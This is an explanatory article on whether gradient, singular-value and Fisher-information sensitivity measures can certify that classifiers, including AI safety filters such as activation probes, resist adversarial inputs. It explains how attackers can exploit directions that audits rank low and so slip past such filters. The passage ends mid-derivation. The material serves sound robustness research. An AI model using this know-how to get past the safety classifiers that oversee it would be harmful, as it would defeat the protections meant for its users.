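# Can local sensitivity analysis certify a classifier's robustness in every direction an attacker can reach?

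## What it means to certify a classifier in every direction

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or identify the object in a photograph. Most classifiers for text and images are now neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a network give the wrong answer. Inputs changed in this way are called adversarial examples.

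A local sensitivity analysis takes derivatives of the classifier's output at chosen inputs to find which changes to the input move the output most. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within an attacker's reach alters the classifier's decision. Derivatives take little compute even for large networks, while proofs take a lot, so it would be useful if a thorough enough sensitivity analysis could replace a certificate.

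The answer matters for safety filters, which are classifiers that score a prompt, an image or a reply for harm and block whatever scores above a threshold. Some users try to get past these filters, and they need only one direction that the auditor missed.

### Score, threshold and margin

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter of this kind, which Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small classifier monitors the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) throughout every exchange. When the classifier's score passes a threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the exchange, and the system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge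 that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work.

The small classifier is a linear probe, the simplest case. Its score is z(x) = w·x + b, where x is a vector of activations, w a vector of learned weights and b an offset. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability, and the filter acts when that probability exceeds a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid always rises with z, σ(z) > τ exactly when z > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 1/2, this cut-off is zero. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use this equivalence to do the whole analysis on scores instead of probabilities.

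The margin is the distance between the score and its cut-off. With more than two classes, it is the winning class's score minus the highest score among the others, which is how *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines it. The margin is measured in units of score, but an attacker's changes are measured in units of input, so a large margin helps only if the score cannot fall quickly as the input changes.

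A toy filter with two input numbers might have w = (3, 4), b = −5 and τ = 1/2. The input (1, 1) has a score of 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and a probability of about 0.88, so the filter blocks it with a margin of 2. Real probes work the same way with far longer vectors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 activations, and notes that any movement perpendicular to w does not change the score.

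### What the attacker can reach

The reachable set R(x) contains every input that an attacker can produce from x under stated rules. Most research limits the attacker by distance. A norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and the norm determines how distance is measured. The 2-norm measures straight-line distance, and the ∞-norm measures the largest change to any single entry. For an image, an ∞-norm ball of radius ε allows every change that shifts no pixel's value by more than ε, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

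A reachable set need not be a ball. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) use a function that changes an image according to a few settings, such as brightness or sideways shift. They define the neighbourhood of an image x as all the images this function can produce from x with settings in a stated range.

How well does a ball match a real attacker? Often badly, according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), who argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most defence papers had studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

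- a given input with changes that no human could detect
- a given input with any changes that preserve its content
- any input that looks real to a human
- any input that carries a required payload
- any input at all

Someone who pirates a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers only need to follow the fight. The result is far from the original in any norm. Similarly, someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can use any wording that gets it.

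Carlini and colleagues agree that the norm-ball model is highly limited, but defend it as a well-defined exercise. They argue that a classifier that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although one that is robust inside the ball may still fail against them. The norm ball is also harder to apply to text, because there is no agreed definition of a ball around a prompt. The definitions below hold for any reachable set, with the norm ball as the example.

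### Exploitable directions and coverage

F(x) is the decision at x. A direction is a unit vector u. It is exploitable at x if, for some step length t > 0, x + tu lies in R(x) and F(x + tu) differs from F(x).

For a norm ball, x has no exploitable direction exactly when the classifier is robust at x. If some x′ in the ball has a different decision from x, then u = (x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖ is an exploitable direction, with step length ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Conversely, an exploitable direction u comes with a point x + tu inside the ball where the decision differs. An auditor who claims to have cleared every direction is therefore claiming that the classifier is robust at x, and needs the same evidence. Clearing a direction requires ruling out a different decision at every step length up to ε, since the decision can change and then change back further out.

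Suppose an attacker can move the toy filter's input from (1, 1) by up to 0.45 in the 2-norm, and an auditor tests each coordinate separately. Lowering the first number by 0.45 reduces the score by 1.35, lowering the second reduces it by 1.8, and raising either increases it. The margin is 2, so all four tests pass. But a step of 0.45 directly against w reduces the score by 5 × 0.45 = 2.25, which gets the input through the filter. A step of that length in any direction within about 27 degrees of this one also gets through, so roughly 15% of all directions are exploitable, and the auditor's four tests missed all of them.

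Coverage puts a number on that failure. It comes in two versions:

- **Over directions:** the share of the exploitable directions on which a check has ruled.
- **Over the reachable set:** the share of R(x) on which a check has ruled.

An auditor wants to measure coverage over exploitable directions, but that requires knowing the full set of them, which nobody does in advance. In the toy example this coverage is zero, which we can tell only because the filter is simple enough to solve by hand. Coverage over the reachable set can be computed once someone has chosen how to weight the parts of R(x), for instance by volume. But even 99.9% coverage can leave an exploitable direction in the remaining 0.1%, and an attacker will look for it there.

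### Four kinds of statement

Reports on robustness mix four kinds of statement, which concern a specific point, at least one point, most points or all points.

| Kind of statement | Logical form | Can it prove robustness at x? | Can it disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at one point | At x, for every direction, as the step length shrinks to zero | No | No |
| Successful attack | For some x′ in R(x), F(x′) ≠ F(x) | No | Yes |
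| Statistical estimate | For all but an estimated share of R(x), F(x′) = F(x) | No | Only if a sampled input flips the decision |
| Certificate | For every x′ in R(x), F(x′) = F(x) | Yes | No |

A derivative gives the rate at which the score changes at x itself, but it doesn't limit how much the score can change over a step of any fixed length. For example, a score might equal 2 while the first input number stays within 0.1 of its starting value, then fall by 1,000 points per unit beyond that. The gradient at the start is zero in every direction, yet a step of 0.11 brings the score to −8. The opposite error is also possible. The score 2 − 1.5·tanh(1000(x₁ − 1)) has a gradient of −1,500 at x₁ = 1 but never drops below 0.5, so the classification doesn't change. Carlini and colleagues warn of defences that resemble the flat case through gradient masking, in which attacks that follow the gradient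 fail even though the harmful inputs still exist.

Linear scores are an exception. The toy filter has the same gradient everywhere, so a step of length t can change the score by at most 5t points, and no step shorter than 0.4 can flip the decision at (1, 1). This is a certificate, but it depends on the score being linear across the whole input space, which no derivative at a single point can establish.

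One adversarial example is enough to show that a classifier is not robust, and *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes such an example as a witness to the failure of robustness. A failed attack is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system before others do, establishes "only the absence of attacks tried".

Statistical methods estimate how common failures are rather than determine whether any exist. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) choose a probability distribution over the inputs of interest, such as a uniform distribution over a norm ball, and estimate the probability that a random draw violates the desired property. Violations are usually too rare for plain sampling, so their method works through a series of levels, each closer to a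 violation than the last. It estimates the probability of getting from each level to the next and multiplies the results. Any violation it finds disproves the property. If it finds none, it reports only that the probability of a violation is below a preset threshold.

That is useful for a system that faces accidents, but much less useful for one that faces attackers, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

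A certificate is a proof that no input in a specified set flips the classifier's decision. Some certificates have a stated error probability, which makes them easy to confuse with statistical estimates. A certificate with an error probability of 0.1% still covers every input in the set, and the 0.1% is the chance that the randomised procedure behind it gave a wrong result. If a statistical estimate gives 0.1%, one in a thousand inputs in the set may flip the decision.

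When a certifier fails to prove that a classifier is robust around an input, the classifier may still be robust there. Many certifiers use approximations for speed, and *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) points out that these will reject some inputs around which no adversarial example exists. Complete methods avoid this by deciding every case exactly, but they take a lot of computing time. In practice, the largest radius proven safe gives a lower bound on the true safe radius, and the shortest successful attack found gives an upper bound.

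The question is whether an auditor who knows the first derivatives of the score at x, and perhaps at a finite number of other inputs, can conclude that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in R(x). If not, which further facts would justify that conclusion?

### Local and global robustness

The word "local" has two meanings here. In "local sensitivity" it refers to vanishingly small steps away from a single point, while in "local robustness" it refers to a whole neighbourhood of definite size around one input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which a classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Local robustness is therefore a claim about infinitely many points, and the shared word "local" does not mean that a local sensitivity analysis establishes it.

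Global robustness concerns every input, but defining it as local robustness at every input is useless. Any classifier that gives at least two different answers has a boundary between them, and inputs right next to the boundary can always be flipped. Researchers have repaired this definition in different ways. Leino and colleagues add an extra output, "abstain", and require that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different real classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave the classifier unchanged and require local robustness only at inputs where its margin is large enough, then search for the smallest margin that suffices. In one experiment, a network classifies handwritten digits and the attacker may blacken a 3-by-3 square at the centre of the image. Within three hours, their program found the exact margin above which this attack cannot change any image's classification from 2 to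 3. There is still no agreed definition of global robustness, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024).

An auditor might certify a safety filter in the neighbourhoods of a thousand known harmful prompts. The proofs would hold within those neighbourhoods but would imply nothing about prompts outside them, and an attacker can start from any prompt.

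### A stable decision and a correct one

A certificate proves that a classifier's output stays the same around an input, whether or not that output is correct. If a filter wrongly lets a harmful prompt through, a certificate around that prompt proves that the filter will also let through every nearby prompt the certificate covers. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), an early paper on certification, states this caveat about its own guarantee, a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary that holds even when the classifier is wrong.

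If the reachable set is too large, it can contain inputs with different correct labels, and a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the set will be wrong on some of them. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that some image classifiers kept their prediction inside the norm ball even though the correct label had changed, and that classifiers trained for robustness were more prone to this than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends the finding to certified classifiers, some of which had a low error rate by the formal measure but a high one when judged by human labellers.

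XSTest, the set of test prompts on which Tsatsos trained his probes, pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Deleting "Python" and changing "process" to "person" turns the first question into the second. If a filter's certificate covers any two word edits to the harmless question, the filter must give both questions the same label and therefore misclassify one.

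## Measuring sensitivity with gradients, singular values and Fisher information

A local sensitivity analysis approximates a classifier near one input with a linear function that has the same value and slopes there. Because this function is linear, an auditor can work out exactly which directions change it most. Whether those directions also change the classifier most depends on how well the linear function fits it, which the auditor can't determine from the derivatives at that input.

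### From a gradient to a Jacobian

For a filter with one score z, the replacement is the first-order expansion

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + ∇z(x)·δ

Here δ is the change to the input, and the gradient ∇z(x) is a list of d slopes, one for each input number. A step of length t directly against the gradient lowers the linear score by t‖∇z(x)‖, more than any other step of that length. Dividing the margin by the length of the gradient therefore estimates the distance to the decision boundary. For the toy filter in the previous section, the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4. This equals the exact distance found there because the filter's score is linear.

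Many classifiers compute several outputs, such as one logit for each class. Stacking the gradients of K outputs as rows gives the K × d Jacobian matrix J(x), and the expansion becomes f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, and the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in output space. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are amplification factors. In the linear replacement, a step of length t along vᵢ moves the outputs by tσᵢ along uᵢ. The largest amplification in any direction is σ₁, the spectral norm of J.

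If a classifier has two inputs and two logits, and the logits' gradients are (3, 0) and (4, 5), its Jacobian has singular values √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The corresponding input directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Raising both inputs by the same small amount therefore moves the logits three times as far as raising one and lowering the other by that amount.

### Power iteration without storing the matrix

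For a hidden layer with 4,096 outputs and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Jacobian has about 617 million entries, and it differs for every image. Power iteration finds σ₁ and v₁ without constructing the full matrix, using two operations that standard deep-learning software provides. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes the method as a series of forward and backward passes through the network.

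A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, carries a direction v through the derivative of each layer in turn, from input to output. The result is the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves along v. A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀu, runs from output to input and returns the gradient of the weighted sum u·f. This is ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The algorithm alternates between them:

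1. Choose a random unit vector v.
2. Compute Jv and rescale it to length 1. Call the result u.
3. Compute Jᵀu and rescale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v stops changing. Then ‖Jv‖ is σ₁ and v is v₁.

The algorithm works because each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which stretches the part of v along vᵢ by σᵢ². The part along v₁ grows fastest and soon dominates. In the two-logit example, it grows nine times as much as the part along v₂ in each round. Starting from v = (1, 0), the estimate of σ₁ is 5 before the first round, 6.67 after it, and correct to three decimal places after the second. To find v₂, the auditor runs the algorithm again and removes the part along v₁ in each round.

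The iteration converges slowly when σ₁ and σ₂ are close. Stopping early underestimates σ₁, because ‖Jv‖ for a unit vector v can never exceed σ₁. In a security audit, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it makes the classifier look less sensitive than it is.

Trying random directions instead is far worse, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to v₁. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, using random matrices with 10,000 dimensions and a rank of 10. The best of 1,000 random directions underlying each estimate of the largest eigenvalue left an error of 99.8%. They reduced the error to 13.9% by compressing each matrix to a 10-by-10 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues before sampling directions. For a classifier, this compression requires its gradients.

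### What the summary numbers leave out

Auditors usually summarize the singular values in a single number. The largest singular value gives the maximum amplification in the linear approximation. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures how unevenly the classifier responds to different directions. It is 3 in the two-logit example. Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, divides the largest singular value by the median instead, to compare the worst direction with a typical one.

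Spectral entropy measures how widely the sensitivity is spread across directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the entropy is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. It is zero when one direction has all the sensitivity and ln r when r directions share it equally. The shares in the example are 0.75 and 0.25, so H is about 0.56. The maximum for two directions is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The condition number and the entropy describe the shape of the spectrum but not its scale. Suppose two classifiers have the same margin at x, but every entry of one's Jacobian is 100 times the corresponding entry of the other's. Both Jacobians have the same condition number and entropy, but the classifier with the larger Jacobian has an estimated distance to the boundary that is 100 times shorter.

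This is why a theorem in Katende's paper can't be right as stated. For small random changes of typical size ε, the theorem bounds the average squared change in the outputs by Kε²exp(H), where K depends only on the number of outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by ten makes the average squared change 100 times larger but leaves the bound unchanged. The proof absorbs the size of the singular values into K.

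Katende's experiments also give little reason to rely on entropy. They compared it with how much a classifier's gradients shift when the image changes slightly, which matters to people who use gradients to explain decisions. Across individual images, the two were only weakly correlated, and the correlation varied between training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, regularisation cut the measured gradient shift from 220 to 51, while entropy rose only from 3.101 to 3.102.

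### A filter with one score has a one-row Jacobian

The toy filter's Jacobian is the single row (3, 4). Its only nonzero singular value is 5, the length of the gradient, and its top singular vector is (0.6, 0.8). Amplification along the only perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is zero.

The same holds for any filter with one score. Its Jacobian has one row and, unless the gradient is zero, exactly one nonzero singular value. For an input of d numbers, the analysis therefore lists the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the gradient as having no effect. The smallest probes that Tsatsos trained take 3,584 activations, which leaves 3,583 such directions.

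For a linear probe the zeros are correct at every step length. For a filter whose score curves, they hold only at x itself.

For a one-score filter, the singular value decomposition adds nothing to the gradient, which a single backward pass already provides. Power iteration converges in one round. The entropy is zero for every such filter, and the condition number is always 1 if the auditor counts only the nonzero singular value, or infinite if the auditor includes the zeros. Since neither number varies from one such filter to another, reporting them gives no information about a particular filter.

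### Getting a richer spectrum

An auditor needs more than one gradient to find more than one sensitive direction. The gradients can come from several logits, a hidden layer, or many inputs.

A filter with two outcomes may compute separate logits for "safe" and "harmful". The Jacobian then has two rows, but the decision depends only on the difference between the logits. Suppose the gradients are again (3, 0) for "safe" and (4, 5) for "harmful", as in the earlier example, and that both logits are exactly linear. The margin of "harmful" over "safe" has the gradient (1, 5), whose length is about 5.10. A step of length 1 against that gradient lowers the margin by 5.10, while a step of length 1 against the top singular vector lowers it by only 4.24. If the margin is 4.5 and the attacker can move the input by 1, the step against the margin gradient changes the decision to "safe", but the step against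 the top singular vector does not. The top singular vector is the direction that moves the pair of logits furthest, but part of that movement shifts both logits equally, which doesn't affect the decision. With more classes, the useful gradients are those of the winning logit minus each of the others.

A hidden layer offers many more rows. If the score is z = w·h(x), where h(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, then the gradient of the score is

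∇z = σ₁(u₁·w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w)v₂ + …

where σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ come from the Jacobian of h. A direction matters to the score through the product of its singular value and the overlap between uᵢ and w. The input direction that disturbs the hidden layer most may have no first-order effect on the score at all, and a direction further down the list may have most of it.

Hidden-layer spectra can also track a useful ability. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, estimated the leading singular values of 26 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector, using Jacobian-vector products along random probe directions. From these they computed (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², an effective number of directions that share the sensitivity, and averaged it over natural images. The averages ranged from about 14 to 30. Encoders with higher averages tended to be better at matching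 images by which shape was in which position (a correlation of 0.69), so an auditor cannot assume that a broad spectrum is a defect. Chung and Kim caution against treating the measure as a general indicator of quality, and they did not test it against attacks.

The remaining approach keeps the single score and pools gradients from n inputs:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇z(xᵢ)∇z(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a d-by-d matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue, and their average M can have up to n nonzero eigenvalues. For a unit vector u, uᵀMu is the mean squared slope of the score along u. The top eigenvectors of M are therefore the directions in which the score is most sensitive on average.

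An attacker can choose an atypical input. Suppose that the gradient is (1, 0) at 999 inputs and (0, 10) at one input. The average matrix M has 0.999 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so the second coordinate ranks far below the first. But at that one input, the score changes ten times faster along the second coordinate than along any direction at the other 999. Averaging also discards the margins, so M cannot be used to identify which inputs lie close to the boundary.

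### Fisher information

Singular values measure changes in logits. The Fisher information matrix measures changes in the output probabilities, which are closer to what a filter acts on. Its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a small change δ,

KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

where F(x) is the average, over the classifier's own output probabilities, of the outer product ∇log p ∇log pᵀ. The direction that changes the probabilities most, to this order of approximation, is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. For a classifier with K logits, Zhang and colleagues show that F = JᵀBJ, where B = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The Fisher matrix thus combines the Jacobian with weights that depend on the classifier's confidence.

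The raw Jacobian includes shifts that add the same amount to every logit, although these leave the probabilities unchanged. The weights in B cancel such shifts. For the two-logit filter above, the top eigenvector of F is the direction (1, 5) that lowers the margin fastest.

With two outcomes and one score, the matrix is simple enough to derive by hand. Let p = σ(z) be the probability of "harmful", where σ is the sigmoid function. Its slope is p(1 − p), so

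∇log p = (1 − p)∇z and ∇log(1 − p) = −p∇z

Weighting the two outer products by the probabilities p and 1 − p gives

F = p(1 − p)²∇z∇zᵀ + (1 − p)p²∇z∇zᵀ = p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ

This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², and its eigenvector points along the gradient. For a one-score filter, Fisher information therefore adds no new direction. It also loses the gradient's sign, because F is the same whether a step raises or lowers the score. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the top eigenvector to generate altered training images. For a two-outcome filter, that vector may point towards the boundary or directly away from it.

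What F adds is the factor p(1 − p), and this factor can reverse the order in which an audit ranks inputs. Consider two inputs to a filter that blocks when z is above zero:

| | Score z | Gradient norm | p(1 − p) | Top Fisher eigenvalue | Linear distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 8 | 10 | 0.000335 | 0.034 | 0.8 |
| Input B | 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 1.0 |

B is almost six times as sensitive as A by the Fisher measure, but A is closer to the boundary. If the score is linear around both inputs, an attacker who can move either input by 0.9 can lower A's score from 8 to −1, which gets it through the filter, but can only lower B's from 1 to 0.1, which leaves it blocked.

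The cause is the shape of the sigmoid. For high scores, p(1 − p) shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra point of z, while the distance z/‖∇z‖ grows only in proportion to z. An input can therefore have a Fisher eigenvalue arbitrarily close to zero and still lie 0.8 from the boundary, if its score and gradient are both large enough. Zhang and colleagues describe regions of high classifier confidence as stable and robust, but input A is a counterexample.

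The approximation behind the measure is also inaccurate at A. For the step of 0.8 that reaches the boundary, ½δᵀFδ is about 0.011, while the actual divergence is about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues found the approximation error negligible in samples of 500 images, but an error that is typically small can still be large for inputs like A.

The linear distance ranks A and B correctly here because it accounts for the margin. It is still an estimate from derivatives at one point, and curvature can make the true distance shorter.

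### How the measures compare with real attacks

In the first work on adversarial examples, in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used the spectral norms (largest singular values) of a network's layers as a conservative measure of its sensitivity. Yoshida and Miyato later trained networks with a penalty on the spectral norm of every weight matrix. The product of these norms bounds σ₁ at all inputs, but the bound can be very loose because it covers parts of the input space where no real data lie.

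Roth and colleagues penalised the Jacobian at the training inputs instead, adding a term proportional to σ₁² to the training loss and computing σ₁ by power iteration. They compared this with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attack has altered. On CIFAR-10, the two methods made networks about equally robust to a ten-step gradient attack. Both substantially reduced the large singular values, whereas the layer-by-layer penalty barely changed them and gave little protection.

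They also measured the angle between successful perturbations and the singular vectors of the last hidden layer. The perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant vectors and less with those that have smaller singular values. The attack itself causes part of this alignment, because each step multiplies a vector by Jᵀ, which amplifies the dominant directions as in power iteration. An attacker who does not follow gradients need not produce the same pattern.

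Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training and their penalty are equivalent under certain conditions, chiefly that the norm ball fits inside a region where the network is exactly linear. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, divide the input space into many such regions. When the ball extends beyond one region, the equivalence is approximate, and its accuracy depends on the training. The networks trained for robustness stayed close to linear throughout the ball used in training. In a normally trained network, the top singular value grew as the input moved away from the starting image, so the value at the image understated the sensitivity nearby.

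Zhang and colleagues asked whether the top Fisher eigenvalue could measure robustness independently of any attack. They trained four image classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG16, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, and the transformer ViT-B/16. The data included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and most measurements used 500 images. They ran two attacks of 20 steps each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly follows the gradient inside a norm ball, which here limited the change to any pixel value to 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that flips the decision.

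For each classifier they reported the mean of the top eigenvalue, where lower should mean more robust, and the mean of its reciprocal, where higher should. These are the results on CIFAR-10, for classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Classifier | Mean top eigenvalue | Mean reciprocal | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
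| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The mean reciprocal ranks the four classifiers in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Four classifiers can be ordered 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to robustness would match by chance about 4% of the time, and a chance match is more likely when several measures and attacks are compared. The mean eigenvalue does not match the order from either attack. By that measure, ViT-B/16 is less sensitive than ResNet18, although both attacks succeeded more often against ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the classifiers had trained against a different attack, but real attackers also use methods that the defender did not train against.

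They also report correlation coefficients of 0.80 to 0.90 between the reciprocal eigenvalue and a robustness measure based on the gradient norm at the same image. These coefficients show that two derivative-based measures agree, but they don't measure correlation with attack success.

The two means can also give opposite results. When ResNet18 classified chest X-rays, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the X-rays were the most sensitive of the three by mean eigenvalue (5.95, the highest) but the least sensitive by mean reciprocal (36.28, also the highest). A few images with very large eigenvalues can dominate the mean eigenvalue, and a few with eigenvalues near zero can dominate the mean reciprocal. For example, in a two-outcome filter, an input with a score of 12 and a gradient norm of 1 has a reciprocal of about 163,000, however close its neighbours are to being misclassified.

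Auditors often can't access a filter's gradients, so Zhang and colleagues offer a version that estimates slopes from small changes in the output along random directions. For ResNet18, it gave 0.0056 on the chest X-rays, compared with 5.95 using gradients, and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.73. Both versions gave higher sensitivity for the X-rays, but the estimates without gradients were too low by factors of roughly 1,000 and 200.

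Zhang and colleagues present the measure as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks. They acknowledge that it depends on the data as well as the classifier, which complicates comparisons between datasets. They also acknowledge that it still requires a lot of computation for language models with billions of parameters. They had not yet applied it to the models on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack.

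A perfect correlation across classifiers would still only help an auditor choose between them. Certifying an input x requires a limit on how far the score can fall anywhere in R(x), which an average over 500 other images does not provide. Adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner attack cut ResNet18's mean eigenvalue on CIFAR-10 from 2.38 to 0.82 and that attack's success rate from 94% to 30%, but PGD still succeeded 87% of the time. Even VGG16, the most robust of the four classifiers on every measure, misclassified more than half of the images it had originally classified correctly when attacked with PGD.

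## Directions that a sensitivity spectrum ranks low

An auditor's ranked list of singular directions can have thousands of entries, and those near the bottom barely change the output. Testing only the top few saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if every successful attack depends on them. Several papers from 2026 offer evidence for a weaker claim, that many attacks rely heavily on those top directions.

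### Evidence that a few directions matter most

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue from the linear approximation. Suppose a classifier has C classes, and let w be the gradient of the closest rival class's logit minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. The smallest change that makes the two logits equal is a step along w. Since w is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, this step lies in the space that the rows span, which has at most C dimensions. C is usually far smaller than the number of inputs, which may be 150,000 for an image. For a filter with one score, the space is a single line, and the argument reduces to the earlier result that the shortest route to the boundary follows the gradient.

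The argument applies only to the shortest step, and an attacker who can take a longer one can also use other directions. Against the toy filter, an attacker with a step of 0.45 can move about 27 degrees away from the best direction and still succeed. Liu and colleagues extend their argument to attacks that take many steps, because each step is a combination of Jacobian rows. But the Jacobian changes as the input moves, so each of twenty steps against a one-score filter can follow a different line.

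Their measurements concern a different kind of rank. They treated each colour channel as a matrix of pixel values and measured how much an attack changed its singular values. Across 1,000 images, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero for ImageNet photographs and about 80% for a set of bird photographs. When they rebuilt Carlini–Wagner perturbations using only the top 20% of singular values, the median 2-norm was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals.

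Perturbations that have low rank as image matrices can still span many input directions. Changing one pixel produces a matrix of rank 1, and the single-pixel changes together span the entire input space. In a channel of 224 by 224 pixels, keeping the top 20% of singular values gives a matrix of rank 45, which takes 18,135 numbers to specify, compared with 50,176 for the whole channel.

Liu and colleagues' attack is better evidence for the shortcut. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on the gradients of a reference model, and used it to choose which directions to try against a different model. This improved HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the victim model's decisions. The median perturbation fell from 1.63 to 1.07 against a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. A small family of directions learned from one model therefore contains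 good attacks on another, which helps an attacker, but an auditor can't conclude from this that the remaining directions are safe.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested the remaining directions on a classifier that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They wrote the classifier as a fixed linear map plus a correction that depends on the image, and showed that each layer of ReLU units adds at most one input direction to the correction. The network has seven such layers, counting the extra ones needed to express pooling in ReLU form, so the correction responds to at most seven directions. Their experiment tests the same idea of a small sensitive subspace, although these directions are not the top singular vectors of the full Jacobian, which also includes the fixed map.

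Johnson and Rim let AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, move each image by up to 10% of the image's own length in the 2-norm. It succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. They then deleted the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions:

| What they deleted from each perturbation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.01% |
| Seven random directions | 25.42% |
| The seven directions from the correction | 9.20% |

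Deleting fewer than 1% of the directions removed about two thirds of the successes. The perturbations that still succeeded were no longer than the originals, so an attacker could reach a 9.20% success rate using only the other 777 directions, apart from an adjustment that kept pixel values in range. An attacker who searched those directions from the start might do better, since AutoAttack did not optimize its perturbations to survive the deletion.

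Testing the seven directions one at a time would have missed most of the failures. A step of the full permitted length along one of them fooled the classifier on 0.64% of images, while AutoAttack fooled it on about 44 times as many. Steps of up to three times the permitted length fooled it on 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Combinations of the seven might have revealed more failures, but Johnson and Rim did not report searching them.

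Johnson and Rim also trained a network to resist the changes in output that the correction can cause. For perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's length, it was about as robust as a network adversarially trained with 40 attack steps per update. At 15%, its accuracy under attack was 60.33%, compared with 76.03% for the adversarially trained network. They attribute the gap to larger perturbations switching many units on or off, after which the seven directions no longer describe the network well. They tested only handwritten digits and do not claim that the results carry over to larger images.

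### How far an attacker must go in other directions

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the input along the shortest route. Let g be the unit vector pointing straight at it. A step of length t along a unit vector u covers a distance t(u·g) towards the boundary, so it arrives when

t = r/(u·g)

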